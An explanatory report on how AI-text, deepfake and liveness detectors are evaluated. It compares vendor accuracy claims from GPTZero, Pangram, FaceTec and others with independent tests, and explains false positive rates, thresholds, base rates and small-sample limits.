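# Accuracy Claims and Independent Tests of AI-Text, Deepfake and Liveness Detectors

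## How detectors decide and how their errors are counted

AI-content detectors are programs that take in a text, image, video, recording or capture of someone's face and output a score for how likely it is to be fake. Vendors often advertise accuracy between 95 and 99.9 percent. Academics, journalists and government laboratories have tested many of these products, sometimes confirming those figures and sometimes measuring much lower ones. Comparing an advertised figure with a tested one requires some knowledge of what the detector measures and how testers count its errors.

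### Three products and their buyers

Text detectors estimate whether an AI model wrote a passage. Schools and universities are their best-known customers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers used detectors regularly. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) also mentions businesses that want their product reviews to come from actual customers. A student whose AI-written essay goes undetected gets credit for a machine's work, but a false accusation can do much more harm. Newsday reported that a professor at Adelphi University in New York accused Orion Newby, a first-semester student, of using AI on an essay, citing its voice and a score of 100 percent AI-generated from the detector Turnitin. Two other detectors rated the same essay human-written. Newby sued, and in January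 2026 a judge ordered the university to expunge its finding, which she described as "without valid basis and devoid of reason". By then the family had spent six figures on legal costs.

Deepfake detectors do the same job for images, video and sound. Social platforms, newsrooms and banks have uses for them. Among the harms from missed deepfakes, *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a fraud in which impersonators on a video call cost a multinational firm tens of millions of dollars. An editor who trusts a false alarm throws out a genuine photograph, and whoever appears in it gains an excuse to deny the event.

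Liveness detectors check that a face capture comes from a live person who is present. Banks and public agencies need them when customers enrol or log in from home, with no clerk watching the camera. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two motives for fooling such a system. An attacker may want to pass as somebody else, for instance to get into their bank account, or to avoid recognition, for instance at the door of a casino. If the detector misses an attack, an impostor can empty a customer's account, and if it raises a false alarm, a real customer is locked out.

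### What the detectors learn from

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) sorts text detectors into watermark readers, zero-shot detectors and supervised classifiers. A watermark reader looks for a hidden statistical pattern, and works only if the generator's developer planted one. A zero-shot detector needs no training examples of AI text. It computes some property of the passage, often perplexity, which measures how unlikely the sequence of words is according to a language model. AI models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity counts as evidence of a machine. A supervised classifier trains on large sets of labelled human and AI writing and learns whatever separates them, which may be a general trait of machine prose or a quirk of the training data. Human writing can also show any of these signals, except perhaps a watermark. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?*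 that people writing in a second language may use a narrower vocabulary and that technical fields encourage stock phrases, both of which lower perplexity.

Many image generators build a picture at low resolution and then enlarge it, which leaves regular patterns in the image's frequency spectrum that are invisible to the eye but easy for software to measure. A face swap instead leaves a patch whose texture does not quite match the photograph around it. A detector trained to find one kind of trace may therefore miss another, and compression or resizing can remove the fine detail that detectors rely on. Detectors for cloned voices look for comparable traces in the spectrum of a recording.

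Liveness software has to detect presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a photo, a screen, a mask or an altered face to pass as another person or avoid recognition. Passive software examines ordinary images for signs of paper, glass or silicone. Other systems add hardware, such as depth sensors or near-infrared light, or ask the user to do something, such as turn their head. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds fake video directly into the software. Because there is no paper or screen to find, the software must detect the synthetic video itself or the tampering with the feed.

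### From a score to a verdict

A score becomes a verdict by way of a threshold: an item that scores at or above it counts as a flag, and an item below it passes. Jabarian and Imas put this formally. Let s be the score and τ the threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine items that the detector flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of synthetic items that it misses:

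FPR(τ) = Pr[s ≥ τ | genuine]

FNR(τ) = Pr[s < τ | synthetic]

Fewer genuine and synthetic items reach a higher threshold τ, so raising τ reduces false positives but increases misses. Lowering τ does the reverse, so moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors.

Could a good enough detector escape the trade? Schnell works out the limit for an ideal case. Suppose a text is equally likely to come from a human or an AI source, and the detector knows exactly how probable every possible text is under each. Its best rule is to name the more probable source every time, and it still goes wrong on texts that either could have produced. The smallest achievable error is

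½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources write identically and 1 if no text could come from both. With a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector errs 5 percent of the time. Cleverer software can approach this floor but not go below it. A longer passage can lower the floor, because it may hold more evidence. How much human and machine writing really overlap is a matter for experiment, so the formula rules out perfection without giving an error rate for any product on sale.

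An instructor who reads "98% AI-generated" on a detector's screen will probably take it as a 98 percent chance that a machine wrote the essay. According to Schnell, the number might instead be a raw model score rescaled to look like a probability, a percentile against some reference collection, or the estimated fraction of sentences that look AI-written.

Choosing τ is hard because the best value varies with the material. Jabarian and Imas searched, genre by genre, for the threshold that gave each detector the widest gap between the share of AI text it caught and the share of human text it flagged. For OriginalityAI, a commercial text detector, that threshold was 0.0032 on novel excerpts and 0.7202 on résumés. For its competitor Pangram, it was 0.0021 on restaurant reviews and 1.0 on novels. Part of this variation is harmless, since a detector that scores nearly all human text near 0 and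 nearly all AI text near 1 will do about equally well with any threshold in between. But Jabarian and Imas found these values using texts they already knew to be human or AI-written, whereas a school does not know this about the texts it checks and usually uses the vendor's default setting.

They also propose that a buyer first fix the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, say 0.5 percent, then set the threshold to meet that cap and see how much AI text the detector still catches. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, give similar advice on morph detectors, which look for passport photos that blend two faces so that two people can travel on one document. They suggest an agency might set the threshold so that false alarms stay within what its reviewers can investigate each day. An agency that receives 20,000 photos a day and has staff to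 examine 100 flags needs a false positive rate of at most 0.5 percent, even if that means missing more morphs.

A threshold set on one sample of human writing may also flag a different share of another. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a test of detectors on Kazakh text, set every threshold to flag 1 percent of one batch of human writing. On other human writing, the zero-shot detectors flagged between 0.6 and 1.4 percent, and a simple statistical model flagged 2.2 percent.

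Some products report labels such as "AI", "mixed" or "uncertain" instead of a score, and the tester's choice of which labels count as a flag then works like a threshold. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes a test of the text detectors GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, so any flag was almost certainly wrong. Both products rarely labeled those essays "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" and accepted lower confidence, GPTZero's false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold on the same set.

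Leaving out difficult items can also make a detector look more accurate. Testers call it abstention when a detector refuses to give a verdict, or when they drop an "uncertain" label from the count. If a detector answers on 80 of 100 items and gets 76 right, its accuracy is 95 percent on the items it answered but 76 percent on everything the customer sent it.

### What one accuracy figure can hide

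Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector gets right. Because it pools both kinds of error, it depends heavily on the mix of items in the test. The image set that Deshmukh and colleagues built holds 79 fakes and 21 real photographs, so a program that always answers "fake" scores 79 percent on it. A detector that labels all 21 real photographs correctly but misses 21 of the fakes gets the same score, though a photo desk could get some use out of that detector and none out of the program.

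| | Always answers "fake" | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught (of 79) | 79 | 58 |
| Real images wrongly flagged (of 21) | 21 | 0 |
| False negative rate | 0% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 79% |
| F1 score | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0 | 0.61 |

The useless program even scores higher on F1, another common summary measure. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of fakes caught), so it ignores how many genuine items the detector correctly leaves alone.

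The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) takes in all four possible outcomes. Write TP for fakes flagged, TN for genuine items passed, FP for genuine items flagged and FN for fakes missed. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1, when every answer is wrong, to +1, when every answer is right, and coin-tossing averages 0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because a detector gets a high value only by doing well on both classes. A program that always answers "fake" never labels anything real, so TN and FN are both zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman replace the zeros with a tiny number and find that the coefficient approaches 0 as that number shrinks.

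*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) argues for expected cost over MCC as a single measure. Expected cost multiplies each error rate by how common that class of item is and by a weight for the error. The paper objects that a factor in MCC grows as a system's decisions become more lopsided, which raises the coefficient for reasons other than skill. Expected cost requires someone to state how serious a false accusation is relative to a miss. That is awkward for a leaderboard, but the relative harm of these errors does differ between a school and a bank, and any threshold they choose already implies a weight.

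AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score genuine items higher than fakes. One public detector in the Kazakh test had an AUC of 0.292 and flagged 81.4 percent of human passages. A detector with a high AUC can still give poor verdicts if its threshold is badly placed. If it gives every genuine image 0.1 and every fake 0.4, its AUC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it catches no fakes. The simple model from the Kazakh test, which used only 23 surface features such as the spread of sentence lengths and the rate of punctuation, reached an AUC of 0.979 but missed about a fifth of the machine text at the threshold the researchers had set.

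### The liveness versions of the two rates

Liveness testers use their own terms, which come from ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for such tests. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine, and corresponds to the false negative rate. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that the system rejects as attacks, and corresponds to the false positive rate.

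Testers calculate APCER separately for each "species" of attack, meaning all fakes made by one recipe, such as one type of printed photo or silicone mask. An example in the standard shows why. Two systems face ten species. The first stops 90 percent of all attacks, blocking nine species completely and missing the tenth every time, while the second stops 85 percent of every species. The first has the better pooled figure, but an attacker who discovers the tenth species can reliably get past it. ISO/IEC therefore also define an APCER for the most successful species within a given level of attacker skill and resources. By that measure, the first system could have an error rate of 100 percent and the second 15 percent.

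The standard covers only attacks at the capture device, so an APCER measured under it does not cover injection attacks. It also warns that error rates from one set of attack instruments do not apply to another, and that a different laboratory may not get the same results.

### Base rates

How far a buyer can trust a flag depends on both error rates and on the base rate, the share of all checked items that are synthetic. Suppose a text detector that catches 90 percent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest is run on 10,000 essays.

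| | 10% of essays AI-written | 1% of essays AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 90 |
| Wrong flags | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 91% | 48% |
| Accuracy | 98.1% | 98.9% |

The detector is identical in both columns. Where cheating is common, about one accused student in eleven is innocent. Where it is rare, more than half are. Accuracy, meanwhile, goes slightly up, because a set that is almost entirely human contains more easy items to get right. With b for the base rate, the share of correct flags is

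b × (1 − FNR) / [b × (1 − FNR) + (1 − b) × FPR]

Schnell calculates how often a weaker detector's flags are correct if it classifies 95 percent of human essays and 95 percent of AI essays correctly. The answer is 95 percent of the time when half the essays are AI-written, but about 16 percent when one in a hundred is.

Buyers seldom know the base rate. Ngan and Grother write that nobody knows how common morphed passport photos are, and that it is hard to find out without detection software. But a buyer who knows both of a detector's error rates can work out the base rate from the share of items it flags. In the right-hand column, the detector flags 189 essays out of 10,000, or 1.89 percent. Subtracting the false positive rate of 1 percent, then dividing by the difference between the catch rate and the false positive rate (0.89), gives the true base rate of 1 percent. A buyer who has only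 an accuracy figure cannot do this calculation.

A student who submits 40 essays they wrote themselves to a detector with a 1 percent false positive rate has about a one in three chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably are not, because a writer whose style resembles machine prose will keep that style from one essay to the next. Some students may therefore collect several false flags and most none.

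### How many error-free trials a claim needs

Very low error rates are hard to measure, because a small test may contain no errors even when the true rate is above zero. Under the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, if an event does not occur in n trials, its true rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

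If the true error rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the largest p compatible with an error-free run is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

To support a claim of one false positive in 10,000, then, a vendor needs to test about 30,000 genuine items without an error. With one error, the 3 rises to about 4.7 and the vendor needs about 47,000 items. Most independent tests are far smaller. A detector that correctly passes all 21 real photographs in the set from Deshmukh and colleagues could still have a false positive rate of 13 percent (calculated exactly, because 21 items are too few for the shortcut). Pangram flagged none of the 1,000 human-written novel excerpts that Jabarian and Imas gave it, which supports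 a rate below 0.3 percent on such text, though that figure is slightly generous because they had tuned the threshold on the same excerpts.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the items the detector will be used on. If a detector wrongly flagged none of 30,000 news articles from before 2020, that would support a false-flag rate of one in 10,000 for news articles, but not for homework by teenagers writing in their second language.

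## What vendors claim and how they test themselves

Vendors run most of the tests large enough to support an error rate of one in 10,000, and most advertised figures come from such tests. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) lists what text-detection vendors were claiming between December 2025 and May 2026. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), written for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, lists the claims of image-detection vendors. The table combines these with claims from vendors' announcements, the trade press and one liveness vendor.

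| Product | Date of claim | Advertised figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.0 (text) | December 2025 | 99.98% | AI text recognised |
| Pangram 4 (text) | July 2026 | 99.66%; 0.0041% | AI text caught; human text flagged |
| GPTZero 4.1b (text) | February 2026 | 99.39% | Accuracy over five kinds of writing |
| GPTZero 4.3b (text) | By May 2026 | 99.76%; 0.08% | Accuracy and false positives over four kinds of writing |
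| Turnitin (text) | Cited in 2026 | Under 1%; under 4% | Human documents flagged; human sentences flagged |
| Undetectable AI (text) | By May 2026 | Over 99% | Accuracy |
| Pangram image detector | July 2026 | 99.5% | Accuracy in internal tests |
| AI or Not (images) | May 2026 | 98.9% | Accuracy on a public academic data set |
| ScamAI (images) | May 2026 | 95.3% | Accuracy |
| FaceTec (liveness) | 2020, from a 2018 test | 100% | Attacks blocked |

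Pangram advertises 99.98 percent accuracy, but the figure is a catch rate, the share of AI text that the detector flags. The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy* describes it as accuracy in recognising AI text and gives the false positive rate separately. The company later tested its Pangram 3 series on a new set built for version 4. Kharisma (2026), who uses Pangram to check a software company's blog posts, reports in *Pangram 4 review* that the older model missed 1.99 percent of the AI text in that set. That is about 100 times the miss rate that a 99.98 percent catch rate implies. Version 4 missed 0.34 percent, which matches the catch rate in The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). After version 4 launched, Pangram's homepage still advertised 99.98 percent, and eesel's *Pangram 4* found "99.9%+" and "over 99%"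 elsewhere on the site. Pangram (2026) gave a false positive rate of one in 10,000 in the launch press release, while the model card gave one in 24,000.

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* cites two false-positive rates from Turnitin, one for documents and one for sentences. They are consistent because the document rate applies only when the software marks at least 20 percent of a text as AI-written. At the 4 percent sentence rate, the software would wrongly flag an average of two sentences in a genuine 50-sentence essay. The document rate does not include an essay with only two flagged sentences, though a teacher may still see the flags.

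Vendors also publish test results for one another's detectors. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) gave Originality.ai a false positive rate of 9.24 percent. GPTZero measured 4.79 percent on 3,000 samples, and its current benchmark lists 1.88 percent. Both the product and the test texts changed between these tests, so the figures are weak evidence of whether Originality.ai improved. Each tester came first in its own test. Pangram reported a score of 99 percent for itself in 2024 and less than 95 for every commercial competitor, while GPTZero's current benchmark puts GPTZero ahead of Pangram by 99.76 to 97.78 percent. GPTZero's comparison excludes two large vendors because Turnitin gives access only to educators and Copyleaks blocked GPTZero's account, citing its terms of service.

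Vendors of image detectors disclose less. AI or Not claims 98.9 percent accuracy based on its own evaluation on "a recent public academic data set", which it does not name. ScamAI claims 95.3 percent but notes that accuracy varies with the type of media and the attack. According to Blachez and colleagues, Sightengine and Hive cite outside studies that ranked them first. ZeroGPT publishes no accuracy figure for its image detector.

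For liveness, FaceTec (2020) advertises "a perfect 100% anti-spoofing score". Over twelve days, the test laboratory iBeta made more than 3,300 attempts to fool FaceTec's software with photos, videos, masks and dolls, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, that would support an APCER below 0.1 percent for those attacks. But they may not be independent, because one mask can be used many times, and FaceTec warns that "changing one small variable" can decide whether a fake gets through. FaceTec's document gives no BPCER, the rate at which real users are rejected, and software that rejected every face would also score 100 percent.

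### GPTZero's benchmark

*GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervised classifier that the company trained on more than 28 million documents, over half of them news articles. The paper reports tests of version 4.1b on scientific abstracts, creative writing, essays, peer reviews and product reviews. Each set holds 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI counterparts, 250 each from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking* (Adam and Cui), the company's marketing page, repeats the design for version 4.3b without the abstracts.

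The human texts come from GPTZero's own database, after steps to exclude anything the detector had trained on. An AI model then writes a counterpart to each text from a prompt that matches its details. The peer reviews predate 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have written them. Adam and Cui describe the other three sets only as filtered "web-scale data".

For commercial products, the testers use the default verdict a customer would see, which is fair. They do not publish the threshold behind GPTZero's verdict, but they disclose that the software changes low-confidence "AI" and "mixed" results to "human". It does this because most users never set a threshold and a false allegation can harm a writer.

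Any remaining "mixed" verdict counts as AI. These test sets contain only fully human and fully AI texts, so a "mixed" verdict counts as a catch on an AI text and as a false positive on a human text. This raises both the catch rate and the false positive rate compared with counting "mixed" as human. In its own test of detectors, the research group Epoch AI instead counted an AI text as caught only if the verdict was a clean "AI".

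The advertised false positive rate of 0.08 percent is based on three wrong flags in 4,000 human texts. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could be as high as 0.19 percent. Adam and Cui also advertise a precision of 99.93 percent, but half of their test texts are AI-written. If only one text in a hundred were AI-written, the same error rates would give a precision of about 93 percent.

In their paper, Adam and colleagues write that only GPTZero combined a false positive rate under 1 percent in every domain with a catch rate above 97 percent. Pangram also met the first half of that test. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, accuracy is the average of the catch rate (recall) and the share of human texts passed, so

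FPR = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

In the published figures, Pangram's false positive rate is about 0.2 percent on essays and close to zero on the other four sets. It fell short on recall, catching 87.2 percent of the AI abstracts and 88.8 percent of the AI product reviews. A university worried about false accusations would have little reason to prefer either product based on these numbers, but a review site might prefer GPTZero.

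Outsiders can check part of GPTZero's results. The company keeps its architecture secret but offers its raw predictions. Of the four test sets behind its 99.76 percent figure, it shares the texts of three only with researchers, citing copyright. The paper's appendix describes older test sets, such as 500 abstracts by Mistral models, instead of those behind the main results.

Adam and Cui are right that tests should name the version tested. GPTZero released 15 models in 2025, and they point out that academics often report results for "GPTZero" as if it never changed. Their own page has a similar problem, because its multilingual comparison labels Originality.ai's model "lite-102", while the paper reports nearly identical scores for a different model, "multilang".

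### Pangram's model cards

*Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) is a model card, a developer's short description of a model and its test results. It gives the false positive rate and the number of documents for each of twelve kinds of human writing, about 474,000 documents in all. The rates run from zero on speeches and film scripts to 0.49 percent on poetry. The largest set, 166,194 how-to articles in several languages, has a rate of 0.04 percent. The model card also reports that the detector missed 0.00 percent of AI-written academic text, 0.23 percent of AI-written creative text and 1.50 percent of a random sample of AI text from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

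They also scored Pangram on three outside data sets. It flagged none of 91 essays by non-native English writers, whose work earlier detectors had often wrongly flagged. With a sample that small, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, compared with the 0.02 percent reported on 62,971 pieces of academic English.

Pangram scores text from 0 to 1. It labels scores up to 0.25 "human" and scores from 0.75 "AI", with two bands in between for light and moderate AI assistance. The card does not specify which of these labels counts as a false positive, or which generators wrote the AI texts. Its figures may also go out of date quickly, since five days after release Pangram shipped a bug fix that changed up to 3 percent of predictions, far more than most of the error rates on the card.

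According to Kharisma's summary of the Pangram 4 card, the company tested the detector on a million English samples from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and on 519,993 AI samples from 26 generators. It wrongly flagged 0.0041 percent of the FineWeb samples, or about 41, which is enough to make the rate solid for ordinary English web prose. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI text in mathematical writing, lists this as the rate Pangram reports for its own labels, so it applies to the verdicts customers get. The miss rate ranges from 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.61 percent for Grok 4.3.

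Pangram also published unfavorable results. On DetectRL, an outside benchmark, version 4 scored below version 3 throughout. On one part of it, a detector built on RoBERTa, an older open language model, had an F1 of 99.75, compared with 96.93 for version 4.

Anyone with an account can repeat Pangram's runs on public benchmarks, so this is the part of its evidence that outsiders can check most easily. Pangram's own staff trust it least, however. Masrour and colleagues warn that nobody should treat a public benchmark as a current measure, because a vendor can easily train on it.

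### Choices that raise a headline number

A vendor can make a detector look better than it will perform in use without stating anything false. The most common way is to test on material that resembles the training data. GPTZero's test texts were new to the model, but they came from the company's own database and from kinds of writing it trains on. Adam and colleagues admit that such results are "overly optimistic" and cannot separate detectors that differ widely on unfamiliar text. In their paper, GPTZero has an AUC of 99.9 percent on all five headline sets. On a harder internal collection of 40,000 documents, some from sources outside the training data, three trial versions of the model reached about 96 percent on the purely human and purely AI texts. The trial versions may be weaker than the product, which could explain part of the difference.

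Masrour and colleagues likewise distinguish between held-out examples from the training sources, which they consider useful for judging how well the model fits, and examples from sources the model has never seen. That is good practice, but their tables do not mark which rows belong to which group. It is unclear from AI or Not's claim whether the company had trained on the public data set it used for the test.

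Another choice vendors make is to test only on complete, unedited AI output, as GPTZero did for its headline catch rate of 99.60 percent. On the same page, Adam and Cui report a rate of 91.80 percent on 1,000 AI texts that had gone through paraphrasing tools or humanizers, which are programs that rewrite AI text to evade detectors. Pangram 3.2 caught 68.11 percent of the same texts. Pangram reports 98.83 percent for version 4 against 13 humanizers that it selected itself. Some companies sell both detectors and humanizers. Karr and colleagues note that Undetectable AI advertises a detector with over 99 percent accuracy and a humanizer that comes with a refund if its output is flagged.

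AI-assisted text is harder to score, and testers have some freedom in defining it. GPTZero recognised 4,175 of 4,631 AI-polished human texts as polished, or 90 percent. Its data counts a text as polished only if it differs from the original by more than a minimum amount and less than a maximum, but the paper does not give either limit. If the 4,631 texts went through that filter, as the paper suggests, the test left out the lightest and heaviest edits, which are the most easily confused with human or AI writing.

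Published accuracy figures leave out some texts. Pangram (2025) gives no verdict on texts under 50 words, so its figures exclude many forum posts and short answers. It also lists source code, technical manuals and templated writing as outside the detector's main scope. Adam and Cui drop a text from a detector's score if the service fails to return an answer. They disclose this and promise to report the share of completed requests, but their tables have columns only for error measures. On 1,000 AI texts, a catch rate must be a multiple of 0.1 percent, yet Pangram's is 98.48 percent on creative writing and 86.56 percent on product reviews, so some texts must be missing from both calculations. Their absence could have helped or hurt Pangram, depending on which texts they were.

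A vendor can also set the detection threshold using the same texts it tests on. Suppose it scores 1,000 human texts and places the threshold just above the highest score. The test then shows no false positives, however poor the detector is. The next human text from the same source would still have about a one in 1,001 chance of scoring higher than all the others, so the real false positive rate would be about 0.1 percent. Neither GPTZero nor Pangram reports doing this, but their documents do not always rule it out. Adam and colleagues show the benefit of their "human" adjustment on 27,000 internal samples without saying whether they tuned it on the same samples.

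The choice of label has a similar effect, and Pangram published enough data to measure it. Version 3.0 labeled 0.0064 percent of human essays "fully AI-generated", or about one in 15,000. It labeled another 0.14 percent as slightly AI-assisted and 0.013 percent as moderately AI-assisted. A school that forbids any use of AI would count all three labels, which gives a false positive rate of 0.16 percent, or about one in 625. That is 25 times the rate for the "fully AI-generated" label alone.

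Finally, an average false positive rate can hide large differences between kinds of writing. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* puts the overall rate at about one in 10,000 and notes that it varies by kind of writing. On the card for version 3.3, six of the twelve kinds of human writing meet that figure. Weighting all twelve by their number of documents gives an overall rate of roughly 0.04 percent, or one in 2,500. Poetry makes up less than 3 percent of those documents but produces about a third of the false positives. We can calculate this only because Pangram publishes each rate with its sample size.

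GPTZero's 99.76 percent is an average across four kinds of writing. Including the multilingual and humanizer tests from the same page, where it scores 98.79 and 95.70 percent, would lower the average to 98.9. Pangram's miss rate also varies by language. Version 4 misses 0.34 percent of AI text in English, 1.24 percent across 18 languages and 5.32 percent in Urdu, so a school checking Urdu essays would get about 16 times as many misses as the English figure suggests.

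## Text detectors tested on writing of known origin

Vendors keep most of their test texts private, so outsiders who want to check an advertised error rate need other texts whose authorship is certain. They can take human writing and have AI models produce a counterpart to each piece. This measures both false positives and misses, but the AI text is written for the test. They can also run a detector only on text that people wrote before chatbots existed, where every flag is an error. This measures false positives on writing people produced for their own purposes, but it cannot measure misses.

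### Human texts matched with AI versions

*Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, published in 2023 by Debora Weber-Wulff and seven colleagues, covered 14 tools. None reached 80 percent accuracy, and the paper concluded that the tools were neither accurate nor reliable. Two years later, Jabarian and Imas described the independent studies then available, including this one, as out of date because they covered tools built on old techniques.

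Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from public data sets, all from before 2020. Half are excerpts from novels, and the rest are news articles, blog posts, product reviews, restaurant reviews and résumés. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart of about the same length to every passage, which gave 7,968 AI passages. Jabarian and Imas ran all the passages through three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) and one open detector that OpenAI had trained on the output of GPT-2, a much older model. They declared no financial interest in any of the products.

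The table shows each commercial detector's results at its best threshold for each genre. The first figure in each cell is the share of human passages wrongly flagged. The second is the share of AI passages missed from the generator whose text the detector missed most often.

| Genre (human passages) | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels (1,000) | 0.45%; 3.2% | 0.25%; 0.6% | 0%; 0% |
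| News (300) | 1.0%; 1.7% | 0.26%; 1.0% | 0.08%; 0.3% |
| Blogs (200) | 0.5%; 4.5% | 0%; 2.1% | 0%; 1.0% |
| Amazon reviews (200) | 2.4%; 5.0% | 1.7%; 1.6% | 0.5%; 0.5% |
| Résumés (192) | 0%; 0% | 0.13%; 0% | 0%; 0% |
| Restaurant reviews (100) | 1.0%; 7.0% | 2.2%; 4.5% | 0.75%; 2.0% |

The commercial detectors made most of their errors on reviews, which are the shortest texts. The open detector did much worse, wrongly flagging 31 to 78 percent of the human passages, depending on the genre, and missing up to 51 percent of the AI ones. Poor results from an old free model therefore don't show that commercial detectors fail.

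The table's false positive rate of 0.08 percent on news is less than one error in 300 articles, so the published rates must be averages over separate comparisons with the four generators. Each comparison may have had its own threshold, which would mean more tuning than one threshold per genre.

Jabarian and Imas also report results at fixed thresholds, which show how much the tuning helped. With a threshold of 0.5 for every genre, OriginalityAI missed 37 percent of the passages by Claude Opus 4. With tuned thresholds it missed between 0 and 4.4 percent, depending on the genre. Much of the difference comes from the novels, where OriginalityAI gave many AI-written excerpts scores well below 0.5. Nearly all the human excerpts scored lower still, so only the very low tuned threshold separates the two groups.

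Pangram depended on tuning much less. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged none of the 1,992 human passages and missed between 1.3 percent (GPT-4.1) and 2.7 percent (Gemini 2.0 Flash) of the AI ones. Tuning cut its misses to 2 percent or less in every genre. But its best threshold for restaurant reviews was about 0.002, and the labels Pangram later published for version 3.3 classify any score up to 0.25 as "human". If the same labels applied to the older version's scores, a customer who relied on them would have missed some of the AI reviews that the tuned figures count as caught.

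### The policy cap

Comparing detectors at their own best thresholds can also mislead, because one product may catch more AI text only by accepting more false alarms. Jabarian and Imas therefore also compare the detectors under a limit on false positives that a buyer sets in advance, which they call a policy cap. The table shows the range of miss rates across the four generators, with all six genres pooled.

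| Cap on false positives | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100% | 7.5–51% | 1.0–2.1% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.8–23% | 0.1–0.35% |
| 1% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.4–14% | 0.05–0.3% |
| 5% | 0.2–2.9% | 0–0.8% | 0–0.1% |

GPTZero's drop from 100 percent to under 3 percent follows from how the product assigned scores. A false positive cap of 0.5 percent allows nine wrong flags in 1,992 passages. GPTZero made 14 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and apparently all 14 passages shared the highest possible score. The only threshold that met the cap was therefore one that flagged nothing. A school using that version had to accept a false positive rate of about 0.7 percent or not use the detector.

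This corpus is too small to test the strictest cap, one false positive in 10,000. A single wrong flag among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05 percent, five times the cap, and Pangram and OriginalityAI each had one at the setting reported in that row. The results at 0.5 and 1 percent are more reliable and clearly favour Pangram, although the thresholds still come from the same passages used to measure the miss rates.

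In the first of two further checks, Jabarian and Imas tested the detectors on passages under 50 words, 160 of them written by humans. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5 percent of the human passages, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3 percent. The researchers excluded OriginalityAI because it rejected some of the passages. On short news items, Pangram missed up to 22 percent of the AI-written passages and GPTZero up to 44 percent, but those figures represent two and four passages out of nine.

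In the second check, StealthGPT, a humanizer, rewrote every AI passage. Pangram missed at most 5 percent of the rewritten passages in any genre, OriginalityAI missed 2 to 21 percent, and GPTZero missed 26 to 77 percent. GPTZero's later benchmark ranks GPTZero well ahead of Pangram on humanized text. The two tests used different versions of both detectors. GPTZero's also used several paraphrasing tools and humanizers instead of one, and a detector's catch rate against one humanizer is poor evidence of its catch rate against another.

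### What a matched test says about a vendor's claim

Pangram's results came close to its advertised accuracy. It produced no false positives in 1,992 passages, which suggests a rate below about 0.15 percent. That is consistent with the advertised rate of one in 10,000, but the sample is far too small to confirm it. Pangram's catch rate of 97 to 99 percent at a threshold of 0.5 is slightly below the 99.98 percent advertised for version 3.0. GPTZero's false positive rate of 0.7 percent is about nine times the 0.08 percent advertised for version 4.3b. Jabarian and Imas tested the versions on sale in mid-2025, before either vendor made these claims, so the differences may reflect later improvements.

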